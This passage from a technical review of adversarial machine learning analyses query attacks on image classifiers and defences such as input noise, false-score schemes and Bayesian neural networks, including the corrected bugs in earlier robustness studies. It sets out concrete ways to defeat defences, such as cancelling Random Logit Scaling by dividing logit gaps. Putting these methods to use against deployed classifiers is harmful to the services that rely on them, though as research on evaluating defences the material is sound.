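The first part is the signal, with typical size $\mu\|g\|$, and the second is noise, with typical size $\sqrt{2}\,\nu\|g\|$. The ratio of noise to signal is $\sqrt{2}\,\nu/\mu$, so the steepness of the model cancels out and only the size of the noise relative to the probe matters. With $\nu = 0.01$ and a probe of 0.001, the usual length for NES, the noise is 14 times the signal, and the attacker gets even the sign of the slope wrong nearly half the time. Averaging $k$ repeats shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so the attacker needs 200 repeats to bring it down to the size of the signal. ZOO does far worse, because it moves one pixel by 0.0001 while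 the noise moves all 784. If all the pixels matter equally, it needs about four million repeats.

Noise affects Square Attack much less. If a square has 25 pixels that each move by 0.1, and the slopes have equal size $m$ and random sign, the margin typically changes by $0.5m$. With noise of $0.4m$, a comparison between margins that differ by that much is wrong only about one time in ten.

Qin and colleagues prove upper bounds on the attacker's error that grow with $\nu/\mu$. Fu and colleagues object that a guarantee of protection would need lower bounds. They are right, so the case for input noise has to come from experiments.

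On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation radius of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, noise of $\nu = 0.02$ cut the success rate of Bandits from 97% to 52%, but it cut Square Attack's only from 98% to 88% and NES's from 99% to 95%. The network's clean accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6%. The attackers in this test could choose their probe length and repeat each query up to ten times, which probably explains NES's high success rate. However, longer probes estimate the gradient less accurately because they measure the slope over a greater distance. When Qin and colleagues lengthened the probes from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, NES's failure rate rose from 5.1% to 22.8%. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 network on noisy images let them raise $\nu$ to 0.05, which reduced Square Attack's success rate to 62% at a clean accuracy of 92.4%.

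Noise also weakens label-only attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with HopSkipJump, allowing 20,000 queries and a perturbation of Euclidean length up to 5. Noise of 0.01 cut the attack's success rate from 99.6% to 8.4% and the model's clean accuracy from 76.1% to 75.5%. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the same noise changed the label on about a quarter of the queries from four label-only attacks, but on only 2% of clean images.

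### Backpropagation through the noise

An attacker with the weights can backpropagate through the noisy image, which gives

$$\nabla M(x+\nu v) \approx \nabla M(x) + \nu H v$$

where $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient changes from place to place. The error is proportional to the noise and the curvature, and nothing divides it by a tiny probe length. On a straight-line margin $H$ is zero, so backpropagation returns the exact gradient in the very case where a short-probe estimate was mostly noise. The attacker can also just switch the noise off.

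Byun and colleagues accept that noise this small doesn't stop white-box attacks, but they treat this as known and don't measure it. They did test Subspace Attack, a query attack that takes its search directions from the gradients of substitute networks, and found that noise alone was not an effective defence. Attackers could still use the directions if they could find them without estimating slopes between nearby inputs.

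### False scores and true labels

Other defences change only the scores, leaving the network and its predicted labels as they were. The defended model therefore has exactly the same adversarial examples as the undefended network, and an attacker with the weights can find them by running PGD on that network. A label-only attack receives the same labels with or without the defence, as Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both point out about their own methods.

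The starting point for this work is AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2022. Its linear version cuts the range of the true margin into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the slope inside each:

$$D(M) = 2\lfloor M/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - M$$

With $\tau = 6$, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the margin rise and discards the candidate. The attacker can counter this by looking for rises instead. In tests by Fu and colleagues on a WideResNet-50, AAA cut Square Attack's success rate from 98.4% to 26.6%, but the rate recovered to 77.8% when the attacker switched direction after each run of failures. A second version, AAA-sine, mixes rising and falling stretches and is somewhat harder to reverse.

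Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense so that neither direction is reliable. They cut each interval into narrow stripes and alternate between two lines. With their settings, a true margin between 0 and 6 appears as one of

$$M_{\text{high}} = 1.8 + 0.7M, \qquad M_{\text{low}} = 1.8 - 0.3M$$

depending on which stripe, 0.12 wide, it falls in. Suppose the attacker is at a true margin of 5.6, which appears as 5.72. A candidate at 5.0 falls in a low stripe, appears as 0.3 and looks like a triumph. But every smaller margin down to 0 now looks worse than 0.3: 4.0 appears as 0.6, and 3.9, in a high stripe, as 4.53. The search is stuck while the label is still correct. Looking for rises leads to the same trouble on the upper line, where a higher reading means a larger true margin.

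In Random Logit Scaling, Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a new random number $m$ at every query, drawn from the range 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. This raises the ratio of any two probabilities to the power $m$. Suppose a model gives an image an 80% probability of being a "3" and 20% of being an "8", a ratio of 4. With $m = 0.5$, the probability of "3" falls to 67%, and with $m = 10$ it rises to 99.9999%. Most of the difference between the probabilities returned for two queries then comes from $m$.

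This scheme has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss: an attacker who sees the scaled logits, as its threat model allows, can cancel $m$ with a simple division. If the logits are 6, 4 and 0, the defence returns $6m$, $4m$ and 0. The gap between first and second, divided by the gap between first and third, is 1/3 whatever $m$ is. If a candidate changes the logits to 5, 4 and 0, the quotient falls to 1/5, so one query is enough to see the progress. The logarithms of the probabilities give the same quotient as long as no probability has rounded to zero. Dashtbani and colleagues' adaptive attacker averages repeated answers instead, so their figures may well overstate the protection.

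Gradient Confusion works differently. For each query, the defender in Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, computes the true gradient of the margin and then looks for a list of probabilities $\tilde y$ whose own margin $\tilde M$ has a gradient pointing as far away from it as possible:

$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \big\langle \nabla_x M(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde M(x) \big\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat y - \tilde y\|_1 \le 0.5$$

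Here $\hat y$ is the list of scores before the defence alters them. The defence leaves the top label unchanged and adds about 15% to the running time. This is a clear case of the two kinds of robustness being separate, because the defender needs a working gradient, the same one PGD would follow, to keep the scores from revealing it.

### Results under Square Attack

The table gives success rates for Square Attack at a per-pixel radius of 0.05. The first three rows come from Dashtbani and colleagues, the fourth from Fu and colleagues, and the last from Javeri and colleagues, who also measured the accuracy loss shown for AAA-sine. The adaptive column shows the best result among the adaptive attacks each group tried.

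| Defence | Network and query limit | No defence | With defence | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, $\nu = 0.02$ | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10; 10,000 | 100% | 79.0% | 94.9% | 3.4 points |
| AAA-sine | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10; 10,000 | 100% | 45.8% | 81.4% | 0.1 points |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10; 10,000 | 100% | 43.1% | 75.7% | None |
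| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50, ImageNet; 2,500 | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% | None |
| Gradient Confusion | ViT-B/16, ImageNet; 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% | None |

The last two rows look much better than the rest, but both need caution.

Fu and colleagues' strongest adaptive attack uses simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates with a probability that declines over time. It broke 39.1% of images on the defended network and only 41.9% on the undefended one, where ordinary Square Attack broke 98.4%. The annealing attack makes little use of the scores, so 39.1% may be roughly what a nearly blind search achieves, and a search that exploits the remaining information might do better. Fu and colleagues also prove that, for a randomised version of the defence, standard attacks succeed at most about 1 time in 2,000, even with unlimited queries, if the margin starts at 6 or more and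 no step changes it by more than 0.5. Square Attack's success rate of 27.7% is far above that cap, which suggests that many images or steps violate one assumption or the other.

Against Gradient Confusion, both adaptive attacks did worse than plain Square Attack, so they are weak evidence of how a well-designed adaptive attack would do. The limit of 1,000 queries is also a tenth of what Dashtbani and colleagues allow. On CIFAR-10, the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the scores averaged around 25 to 28 degrees during an attack. A small step in a direction less than 90 degrees off still lowers the true margin, so an attacker with more queries could still succeed.

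Random Logit Scaling's success comes partly from rounding, since an $m$ of several hundred pushes most probabilities to 0 or 1. On ImageNet, successful Square Attacks against it took 14 queries on average, compared with 74 on the undefended network. Most of those 14-query successes probably came with the initial stripes or soon after, before the search had contributed much. At a radius of 0.1, Square Attack succeeded on 85.5% of CIFAR-10 images despite the defence.

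### The price of repeated queries

Repeating queries and averaging the answers helps some attacks but not others. Qin and colleagues found that ten repeats per query cut Square Attack's failure rate against input noise on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 12% within the same 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, repeats made NES slightly worse. NES already averages over many random directions, so it probably gains more from trying a new direction than from repeating an old one.

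HopSkipJump needs a much larger query budget. When Byun and colleagues gave it 20 repeats per query and 200,000 queries in total, its success rate against noise on CIFAR-10 rose from 22.7% to 46.6%, still well below the 89.2% it reached with 10,000 queries on the network without noise. They add that the average score over noisy images differs from the clean image's score because the network isn't linear. This is true but doesn't help the defender much, since a slightly smoothed margin is still a good guide for an attack.

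Defenders answer that forcing an attacker to make more queries is itself useful. Queries take time and money, and thousands of nearly identical images may alert whoever runs the service. For a company that keeps its weights secret, making an attack twenty times more expensive is a real gain. That gain disappears once the weights leak, and it is small against an attacker with a good substitute model.

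Dashtbani and colleagues suggest that their defence provides genuine robustness, because doubling the query limit from 5,000 to 10,000 raised Square Attack's success rate by only about 2 points, to 56.4% with the narrower range of $m$. But averaging 100 answers per candidate raised the success rate to 74.1% on the same network. The success rate had levelled off because the search got stuck, even though more adversarial examples existed.

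Every experiment in this section is consistent with the view that flat gradients only hide a weakness. False scores hide adversarial examples from Square Attack much as a masked gradient hides them from PGD. There is good evidence that the two kinds of robustness are separate when robustness means how much effort an attack takes, but defences that leave every label unchanged provide no evidence that they are separate when it means that no adversarial examples exist within $\epsilon$.

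### Networks that redraw their weights

A BNN that draws new weights for each query gives noisy answers, as a model that adds noise to its inputs does, so part of its resistance to score-based attacks may come from this noise. A BNN's noise comes from disagreement between the sampled networks and remains even where the expected gradient is zero, whereas input noise changes the score only where the margin has a slope.

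How much this matters depends on how many networks the BNN averages. In the earlier example, a square lowers the average probability of "3" from 0.92 to 0.85, and an attacker can easily detect the drop when the BNN averages 100 networks. The attacker misjudges that square 6% of the time with 10 networks per query, and 31% of the time with one. Qin and colleagues similarly object that defences that combine many noisy predictions give the attacker a more accurate estimate.

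Two defences improve resistance to gradient-free attacks by adding noise inside the network, and neither uses a posterior or relies on gradients that cancel. Random Self-Ensemble adds Gaussian noise to the input of each convolutional layer. In Byun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, it cut HopSkipJump's success rate from 89.2% to 23.4% at 10,000 queries, although clean accuracy also fell, from 91.3% to 83.4%. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to the hidden features of an already trained network and reports better resistance to both score-based and label-only attacks.

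If a BNN resists attacks because its answers are noisy, the protection should shrink as it averages more networks, and disappear if the attacker can reuse the same weights for every query. If it resists because it has no adversarial examples to find, the protection should survive both changes. ZOO is the least useful attack for telling these explanations apart, because its small finite-difference steps would fail whether the answers are noisy or the expected gradient is flat.

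## What gradient-free attacks find on Bayesian neural networks

Two of the main studies of gradient-free attacks on BNNs, both co-written by Matthew Wicker and Luca Laurenti, reported different results. In 2020, Yuan and colleagues reported that a genetic search found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images that BNNs still classified correctly after PGD. In 2022, Bortolussi and colleagues reported that BNNs were substantially more robust than ordinary networks to ZOO, the only gradient-free attack they used. The results are compatible, because ZOO also did badly against the most nearly exact BNNs in the 2020 experiment.

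### The 2020 comparison

Yuan and colleagues trained BNNs with five inference methods: HMC, Bayes by Backprop, VOGN, Noisy Adam and SWAG. VOGN and Noisy Adam are forms of VI that modify an ordinary training algorithm to fit a normal distribution over the weights. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights that SGD passes through late in training. If that distribution has no spread, SWAG is the same as SGD.

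The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 128 to 2,048 neurons and at least 95% accuracy without an attack. The Fashion MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 neurons each and 80% to 90% accuracy. The perturbation radius was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion MNIST, and each accuracy figure comes from 500 test images.

Four attacks competed on these networks:

- **PGD** ran for 5 rounds with 1 restart, using the gradient averaged over sampled networks.
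- **ZOO** supplied a finite-difference estimate of the gradient, which the attacker then used in PGD. This replaces the optimiser of the original ZOO attack.
- **The substitute attack** ran PGD on an ordinary network trained to reproduce the BNN's predictions.
- **The genetic attack** bred perturbations that lowered the averaged probability of the correct label.

The paper calls the substitute attack BPDA, for "backward pass differentiable approximation", but Athalye and colleagues use that name for a different technique. Theirs works around steps that lack a usable derivative and still runs the defended model. The substitute attack doesn't run the BNN during its search, so it is a transfer attack.

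Yuan and colleagues estimate that their PGD attack takes as much computation as 1,000 rounds on an ordinary network, assuming 100 sampled networks per gradient. This is a fair measure of the attack's computation but not of its strength, because averaging over 100 networks makes each step more accurate without giving the attack more steps. It still has only a few steps to follow a curved loss surface.

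### What each attack found

The HMC networks trained on MNIST had at least 95% accuracy without an attack and about 95% under PGD, so PGD found very few adversarial examples. ZOO was about as effective as PGD, the substitute attack was considerably more effective, and the genetic attack was the most effective.

Yuan and colleagues describe the genetic attack as "up to 40% more effective" than PGD. Their introduction makes clear that this means up to 40% of the images that survived the gradient-based attacks. If 95% of the test set survived those attacks, the genetic attack would break another 38% of the test set, lowering robust accuracy to about 57%. A 40% relative gain over PGD would raise the share of broken images only from 5% to 7%. The 40% figure is the largest gain they found, not the average over network widths.

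PGD became more effective as the posterior approximation became rougher, and it left the SWAG networks with about 10% accuracy on MNIST. The genetic attack was still more effective than PGD on MNIST for every inference method.

The Fashion MNIST results were more mixed. On the HMC networks, the genetic attack was again the strongest, improving on PGD by up to 30%. With the other four inference methods, PGD was the strongest and the genetic attack was slightly weaker. Yuan and colleagues suggest that VI approximates the posterior poorly on harder data, which leaves the network with a gradient that PGD can use.

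These results make the HMC finding more convincing. On Fashion MNIST, the genetic attack outperformed PGD only on the networks where the gradient seemed least useful, as one would expect from gradient masking. If it were simply stronger than a short PGD run, it should have outperformed PGD on all of them. The MNIST results are less clear because the genetic attack outperformed PGD even on the SWAG networks, where PGD worked well. Some of its advantage on MNIST may therefore come from PGD's small number of rounds.

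The substitute attack provides the best evidence of masking because it differs least from PGD on the BNN itself, changing only the source of the gradient, which it takes from an ordinary network. This made it considerably more effective on the HMC networks trained on MNIST, so those BNNs had adversarial examples within $\epsilon$ that PGD missed when it used the BNN's own gradient. Averaging hadn't removed the weakness from these networks, though the exact posterior might behave differently.

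Bayesian inference may have reduced the network's vulnerability to attack. Yuan and colleagues note that even under the genetic attack, its robust accuracy of 57% was still considerably higher than the figures usually reported for SGD networks. For example, an SGD network that Bortolussi and colleagues tested at the same radius kept 33.4% accuracy under PGD. But the 57% is only an upper bound, and a longer search might have closed the gap. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many generations the search ran for or how many candidates it kept.

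### Why the genetic attack can succeed where ZOO fails

ZOO measures how the output changes when one pixel changes slightly, while the genetic attack compares whole images in which many pixels have already changed a lot. Extending the earlier example of two networks with opposite slopes to a whole digit shows why this difference matters.

Suppose there is a pattern of signs $s_i$, one for each of the 784 pixels, and let $u = \sum_i s_i \eta_i$ measure how closely a perturbation follows it. The opposite slopes again cancel in the average, which leaves

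$$\bar M(u) = 0.9 - 0.001u^2$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $u$ can range from $-78.4$ to $78.4$. The label changes once $|u|$ exceeds 30, so the model has adversarial examples well within the permitted radius.

If ZOO starts at the original image, its two probes give the same margin for every pixel, so it has no direction to follow.

The genetic attack starts with perturbations that set each pixel at random to $+0.1$ or $-0.1$. Most of these changes cancel, so the size of $u$ is typically about 2.8, but it varies between candidates. For example, candidates with $u = 1$ and $u = 4$ have margins of 0.899 and 0.884, so selection favours the second. Crossover and mutation then produce new candidates, some with a larger $u$. A typical starting candidate matches the pattern, or its exact opposite, on about 406 pixels. The attack succeeds once a candidate matches on more than 542, without using the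 slope at the original image.

A random starting point would help ZOO if the model returned exact outputs. At a random point within the permitted range, $u$ is typically about 1.6 in size, so the slope for each pixel is about 0.003 and ZOO's two probes differ by about 0.0000006. If the BNN draws 100 new networks for each query, the sampling error could be around 0.014, as in the earlier example, over 20,000 times the difference between the probes. The genetic attack's two candidates differ by 0.015, so the attacker would still usually keep the better one.

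This example doesn't fully explain why PGD failed on the HMC networks. From the same random point, backpropagation through a fixed set of networks would give the correct sign for every pixel, and five steps of 0.02 would change the label. If PGD had a random start, either the HMC networks must have been flat over a much larger area or the attack code must have returned useless gradients. Feng and colleagues later found that code from two related papers had faults that made its gradients useless.

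### How much was luck?

The genetic attack also has an advantage that has nothing to do with selection. If PGD's gradient signs are pure noise, its steps mostly cancel. Five random steps of 0.02 leave a pixel only about 0.04 from its original value on average, less than half the permitted change. The genetic attack moves every pixel by the full 0.1 from the start. (The main text of the paper describes starting perturbations drawn uniformly from the permitted range, which would be weaker, but the appendix uses only the two extremes.)

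Random-sign perturbations of this size can do some damage, and in tests by Carbone and colleagues they did more damage to an HMC network than PGD did. The genetic attack starts with a population of such perturbations, so on some images it could beat PGD before breeding any new candidates.

Yuan and colleagues didn't report a control attack that tries the same number of random perturbations without selection or crossover, so we can't tell how much of the improvement of up to 40% comes from the search itself. The substitute attack follows a gradient and still did considerably better than PGD, which suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation.

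### The ZOO experiment

Bortolussi and colleagues used ZOO to attack the most accurate of the more than 1,000 networks they had compared. On both MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the attack was substantially less effective on BNNs than on ordinary networks. HMC networks were the most robust, followed by VI networks. Based on this, the researchers suggest that a more accurate posterior may also make a model more robust to gradient-free attacks.

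They chose ZOO because earlier work had shown it could be effective against networks with obfuscated or vanishing gradients. Its effectiveness depends on why the gradient is missing. If the software can't differentiate part of a model but the output still changes smoothly with the input, ZOO can measure the slope that backpropagation can't compute. But if the averaged output is flat, as the theorem on infinitely wide BNNs predicts for directions away from the data, there is no slope for ZOO to measure.

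The 2020 and 2022 studies agree on ZOO, the attack that both used. Yuan and colleagues found that ZOO and PGD had similar success on HMC networks, and Bortolussi and colleagues found that ZOO followed the same pattern as gradient-based attacks. The apparent conflict comes from treating ZOO as representative of all gradient-free attacks, as the 2022 abstract does when it describes BNNs as robust to "both gradient-based and gradient-free adversarial attacks".

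Like the FGSM comparison, the experiment scores each network by the largest change in any label's probability, averaged over the images, and not by robust accuracy. For $N$ test images $x_j$ and their attacked versions $\tilde x_j$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_k \big|\langle f_k(x_j)\rangle - \langle f_k(\tilde x_j)\rangle\big|$$

Suppose an attack lowers an ordinary network's probability for the correct label from 0.99 to 0.55. The probability changes by 0.44, but the network still classifies the image correctly. In a less confident BNN, the probability of the correct label might fall from 0.50 to 0.42 while that of a wrong label rises from 0.42 to 0.50. The BNN now misclassifies the image, although its probability for the correct label changed by only 0.08. Judged by the size of the change in probability, the BNN looks more than five times as robust as the ordinary network.

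Such cases may be unusual, but averaging tends to make predictions less extreme, so the measure could favour BNNs. The results are also harder to interpret because Bortolussi and colleagues used a separate radius for each training method, as in their FGSM comparison. If the more robust methods had larger radii, which seems likely, the results understate the BNNs' advantage under this measure.

The 2025 journal version by Bortolussi and colleagues still uses ZOO as its only gradient-free attack. It cites the 2020 experiment as evidence that BNNs are more robust to gradient-free attacks. That is true in comparison with ordinary networks, but the paper leaves out the most relevant finding here, that a genetic attack broke many images that had survived PGD. The attack's absence is strange because two of the paper's authors had helped develop it.

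### What the direct tests leave open

Neither experiment used Square Attack or a decision-based attack. Of the decision-based attacks, HopSkipJump would be especially useful because it doesn't need a gradient at the original image. Square Attack would be a good check on the genetic attack because it also makes large changes but has published results on many other models.

The networks were also small by the standards of image classification, but many were large for HMC, which has a practical limit of a few hundred thousand parameters. The MNIST networks in the 2020 experiment had between about 100,000 and 1.6 million parameters, and the smallest Fashion MNIST network had about 670,000. The samples for the larger networks may have been far from the exact posterior, so the genetic attack's success on them doesn't refute a theorem about exact posteriors, and their resistance to PGD is weak evidence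 that the theorem describes real networks.

Feng and colleagues don't fill this gap because they used only gradient-based attacks. They considered AutoAttack, a standard suite that includes Square Attack, unnecessary because the gradient-based attacks had already broken every BNN they tested. Their approach is a reasonable way to refute a claim of robustness, but it doesn't show how a BNN that withstood a well-implemented PGD attack would fare against a gradient-free one.

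### Attacks made on an ordinary network

Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested larger networks and more attacks, including Square Attack and SPSA, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*. Their datasets were GTSRB, which contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and PlanesNet, which contains satellite images with or without an aircraft. All the networks followed VGG-16, a standard convolutional design. Some BNNs had distributions over all their weights, and others only over the weights of the final classifier.

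Pang and colleagues made every adversarial image on an ordinary network and then tested the BNNs on those images, so all the BNN results are transfer results, even for attacks that usually query their target. The table shows accuracy at a nominal radius of 0.10. The BNN columns give the range over six BNNs, and MIM is a momentum-based variant of PGD.

| Attack on the ordinary network | GTSRB, ordinary | GTSRB, BNNs | PlanesNet, ordinary | PlanesNet, BNNs |
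|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.8% | 53.4–60.0% | 45.4% | 55.8–62.8% |
| PGD | 2.4% | 73.1–78.8% | 1.8% | 20.7–28.4% |
| MIM | 2.3% | 54.0–62.9% | 1.8% | 19.9–26.3% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 67.9–85.7% | 15.5% | 72.6–77.8% |
| SPSA | 3.3% | 3.8% | 49.7% | 60.3–66.5% |

Adversarial images work best on the network they were made for, which would explain most of the table more simply than Pang and colleagues' conclusion that BNNs are remarkably robust. On GTSRB, PGD did far more damage than FGSM to the ordinary network but less than FGSM to the BNNs. This suggests that PGD exploited details of the ordinary network that the BNNs didn't share.

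Square Attack's images may transfer badly because the attack normally stops as soon as its target gives a wrong label. The image may have only just crossed that network's decision boundary, and it is less likely to have also crossed the boundary of a network the attack never queried. The BNNs' high accuracy on these images is almost no evidence of how they would respond if Square Attack queried them directly.

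The comparison lacks a control, a second ordinary network trained from a different random seed. If that network had kept about 75% accuracy on the same images, the BNNs' results would have nothing to do with their posteriors, but if it had kept only 20%, the Bayesian training would be partly responsible for them.

A separate problem with the SPSA results is that the average change to the images exceeded the nominal limit of 0.10, so they don't belong in a comparison at that radius. On GTSRB, SPSA left every network with less than 4% accuracy, but it changed images by 0.29 on average. On PlanesNet, the average change was 0.21. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the changes were large enough for people to see.

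The transfer results on PlanesNet under PGD and MIM are the most informative, because the BNNs did badly. Adversarial images made on an ordinary network, without any access to the BNNs, left them with 20% to 28% accuracy on a two-label task, where random guessing would give 50%. Most of these images therefore worked on the BNNs too. The BNNs were variational approximations, so the result doesn't test an exact posterior, but it shows that this kind of Bayesian averaging left much of the weakness in place.

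Feng and colleagues note that Pang and colleagues released no code for checking the results. Feng and colleagues also suggest that future work study transfer attacks from models without access to the posterior. The PlanesNet results are an early example of such a test. The substitute attack in the 2020 experiment is slightly different because its substitute learned from the BNN's own predictions, which probably makes the attack stronger.

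### BNNs trained on adversarial examples

Adv-BNN was an early method that combined Bayesian averaging with adversarial training. Its designers reported that it was more robust than an adversarially trained network with fixed weights. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019) re-examines this claim on STL-10, a set of colour photographs, using a stronger gradient-based attack that averages the gradient over several draws of the network's random weights before each step. It finds no strong evidence under this attack that Adv-BNN is more robust. This result suggests that the gradients of the sampled networks shared a direction the attacker could use, and that the earlier test underestimated the attacker because it used too few draws.

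In *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) identify another problem with adversarially trained BNNs, which they call mode collapse. Several separate groups of weight settings may fit the training data well, but an approximation to the posterior can settle on just one. They argue that this has made such BNNs less accurate and less robust than they could be, and their training algorithm aims to prevent it.

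Greater variety among the sampled networks could bring real robustness, because one perturbation would have to fool networks that make different mistakes. It could also make their gradients cancel more completely, which would weaken adversarial training, as masked gradients did with k-winners-take-all and thermometer encoding. Accuracy under PGD can't distinguish the two effects, but an attack such as Square Attack or HopSkipJump could if run directly on the averaged prediction.

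Adversarial training doesn't necessarily cause this problem. PGD and SPSA nearly agreed on the adversarially trained network that Uesato and colleagues used as a control. But that network had fixed weights and no averaging to flatten its gradient, so the two attacks may not agree on a BNN. The direct tests by Yuan and colleagues and by Bortolussi and colleagues also may not carry over to BNNs from 2025 and 2026, since they cover only older inference methods on small greyscale images.

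## Whether the Bayesian gradients were really flat

A BNN can stay accurate under PGD because its gradients cancel or because the attack code is faulty, and the accuracy alone doesn't show which. Feng and colleagues found three errors in the code released with *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, the 2020 study in which an HMC network kept 97.0% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. After they corrected the errors, PGD succeeded on nearly every image.

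### Three faults in the attack code

The softmax function turns a network's logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Standard attack packages expect logits, so their loss function applies softmax itself. A BNN has to average probabilities, which means that its networks have already applied softmax, and the package then does so a second time. With ten labels, a prediction of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others turns into

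$$\frac{e}{e + 9} \approx 0.23$$

A prediction that is certain and wrong still gives the correct label a probability of $1/(e+9) \approx 0.09$. The loss therefore stays between 1.46 and 2.46, when it should range from 0 to infinity.

Feng and colleagues found this fault in all the earlier work they examined, and they argue that it weakens the attack. By itself, however, it should have little effect on FGSM or PGD. When a BNN is nearly certain of the right label, the second softmax multiplies the input gradient by about 0.85, which doesn't change the gradient's signs.

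Large logits are a more serious problem. In the earlier example of a digit with a margin of 120, the loss gradient was too small for 32-bit arithmetic and rounded to exactly 0. Feng and colleagues found that this happened to a large fraction of samples in the BNNs they re-evaluated. They divided the logits by 100 while searching for adversarial images, then tested those images on the unscaled network. This reduces a margin of 120 to 1.2, which (with two labels) corresponds to a probability of 0.77 and gives a usable gradient. The test is still fair because the images have to fool the original network.

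In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) had already run into the same problem with VI networks based on the work of Carbone and colleagues. The probability of the correct label effectively reached 1, so they couldn't calculate gradients. FGSM and PGD worked after they switched to a loss by Carlini and Wagner that compares logits directly. An ordinary network with equally large logits would have the same problem, so Bayesian averaging didn't make these gradients vanish.

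The remaining fault is in what the code averages. With $L_i = -\log p_i$ for the loss of sampled network $i$, the published attack follows the average gradient on the left, when it should follow the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss on the right:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \nabla_x L_i \qquad\qquad \frac{\sum_i p_i \nabla_x L_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The published formula gives a network that already gets the image wrong as much weight as any other, even though lowering its probability further would barely change the average prediction. Three sampled networks and two pixels are enough to make the two formulas disagree:

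| | Probability of the correct label | Loss slope at pixel A | Loss slope at pixel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Network 2 | 0.7 | 1 | −1 |
| Network 3 | 0.1 | −3 | 1 |
| Average of the gradients | | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gradient of the average's loss | | 0.75 | 0.13 |

An FGSM step of 0.1 with the published formula darkens pixel A and brightens pixel B. Judging by the slopes at the image, this raises the average probability of the correct label from 0.53 to 0.57, which helps the BNN instead of fooling it. The other formula brightens both pixels and lowers the probability to 0.49, which changes the predicted label if there are only two labels. The published attack does raise the quantity it targets, the average of the three networks' separate losses, from 0.96 to 1.07, because network 3 becomes even more wrong. But $-\log$ is convex, so this average is only an upper bound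 on the BNN's loss, and raising it doesn't guarantee that the BNN's loss will rise.

The two formulas give nearly the same result when every network gives the right label a probability close to 1, so this fault probably matters little on a clean digit and more as the attack approaches the decision boundary. Feng and colleagues corrected all the faults together and don't report how much each one contributed. Rounding is the most likely main cause, because a gradient of exactly zero stops an attack, while the other two faults only misdirect it.

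### Accuracy after the corrections

The table shows accuracy on MNIST as the 2020 study reported it and as Feng and colleagues measured it with the corrected attacks.

| Network | No attack | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.9% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| VI | 97.4% | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The original figure of 97.0% was suspicious because the HMC network in that study had a clean accuracy of only about 95%. PGD had apparently caused almost no misclassifications. However, the attack ran on only 500 images, so the two-point difference could be chance.

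The faults don't account for all of the fall from 97.0% to 2.19%, because the two tests used different attack settings. The 2020 study used $\epsilon = 0.1$ and ran PGD for 15 iterations. (Its FGSM function defaults to 0.3, but the paper gives 0.1.) Feng and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.3$, the usual radius for MNIST, and ran 40 iterations. An ordinary network also loses almost all its accuracy at that radius. They don't report results for the corrected attack on the 2020 networks at 0.1, which would have separated the effect of the code from the effect of the radius.

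On Fashion MNIST, both studies attacked their networks at the same radius, $\epsilon = 0.1$. The 2020 study reported accuracy under PGD of 82.6% for its HMC network and 91.6% for its VI network. Feng and colleagues trained their own BNNs and found accuracies of only 6.7% for HMC and 5.5% for VI. Their networks were convolutional, unlike those in the 2020 study, and the number of rounds also differed, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap of more than 75 points.

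A related comparison keeps both the network and the radius fixed. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed a training penalty meant to make BNNs more robust. Their attack code computed each gradient from a single randomly chosen network, applied softmax twice, and gave PGD a step size of at least 10,000 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, so every iteration pushed each pixel to the edge of its permitted range. After Feng and colleagues corrected the code, accuracy on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.16$ fell from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM and from 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD. FGSM doesn't use the step size, so its drop of about 20 points came from the corrections to the gradient. Even the faulty PGD attack left this model with little accuracy, so these faults don't always make a model look robust when it isn't. They matter most when the logits are also very large.

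The next table shows how ordinary networks and the BNNs that Feng and colleagues trained themselves perform under PGD. FSVI (function-space variational inference) is a newer form of VI that works with distributions over a network's outputs instead of only its weights.

| Training method | MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | Fashion MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 0.031$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.6% | 6.7% | Not tested |
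| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| VI (Bayes by Backprop) | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| FSVI | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
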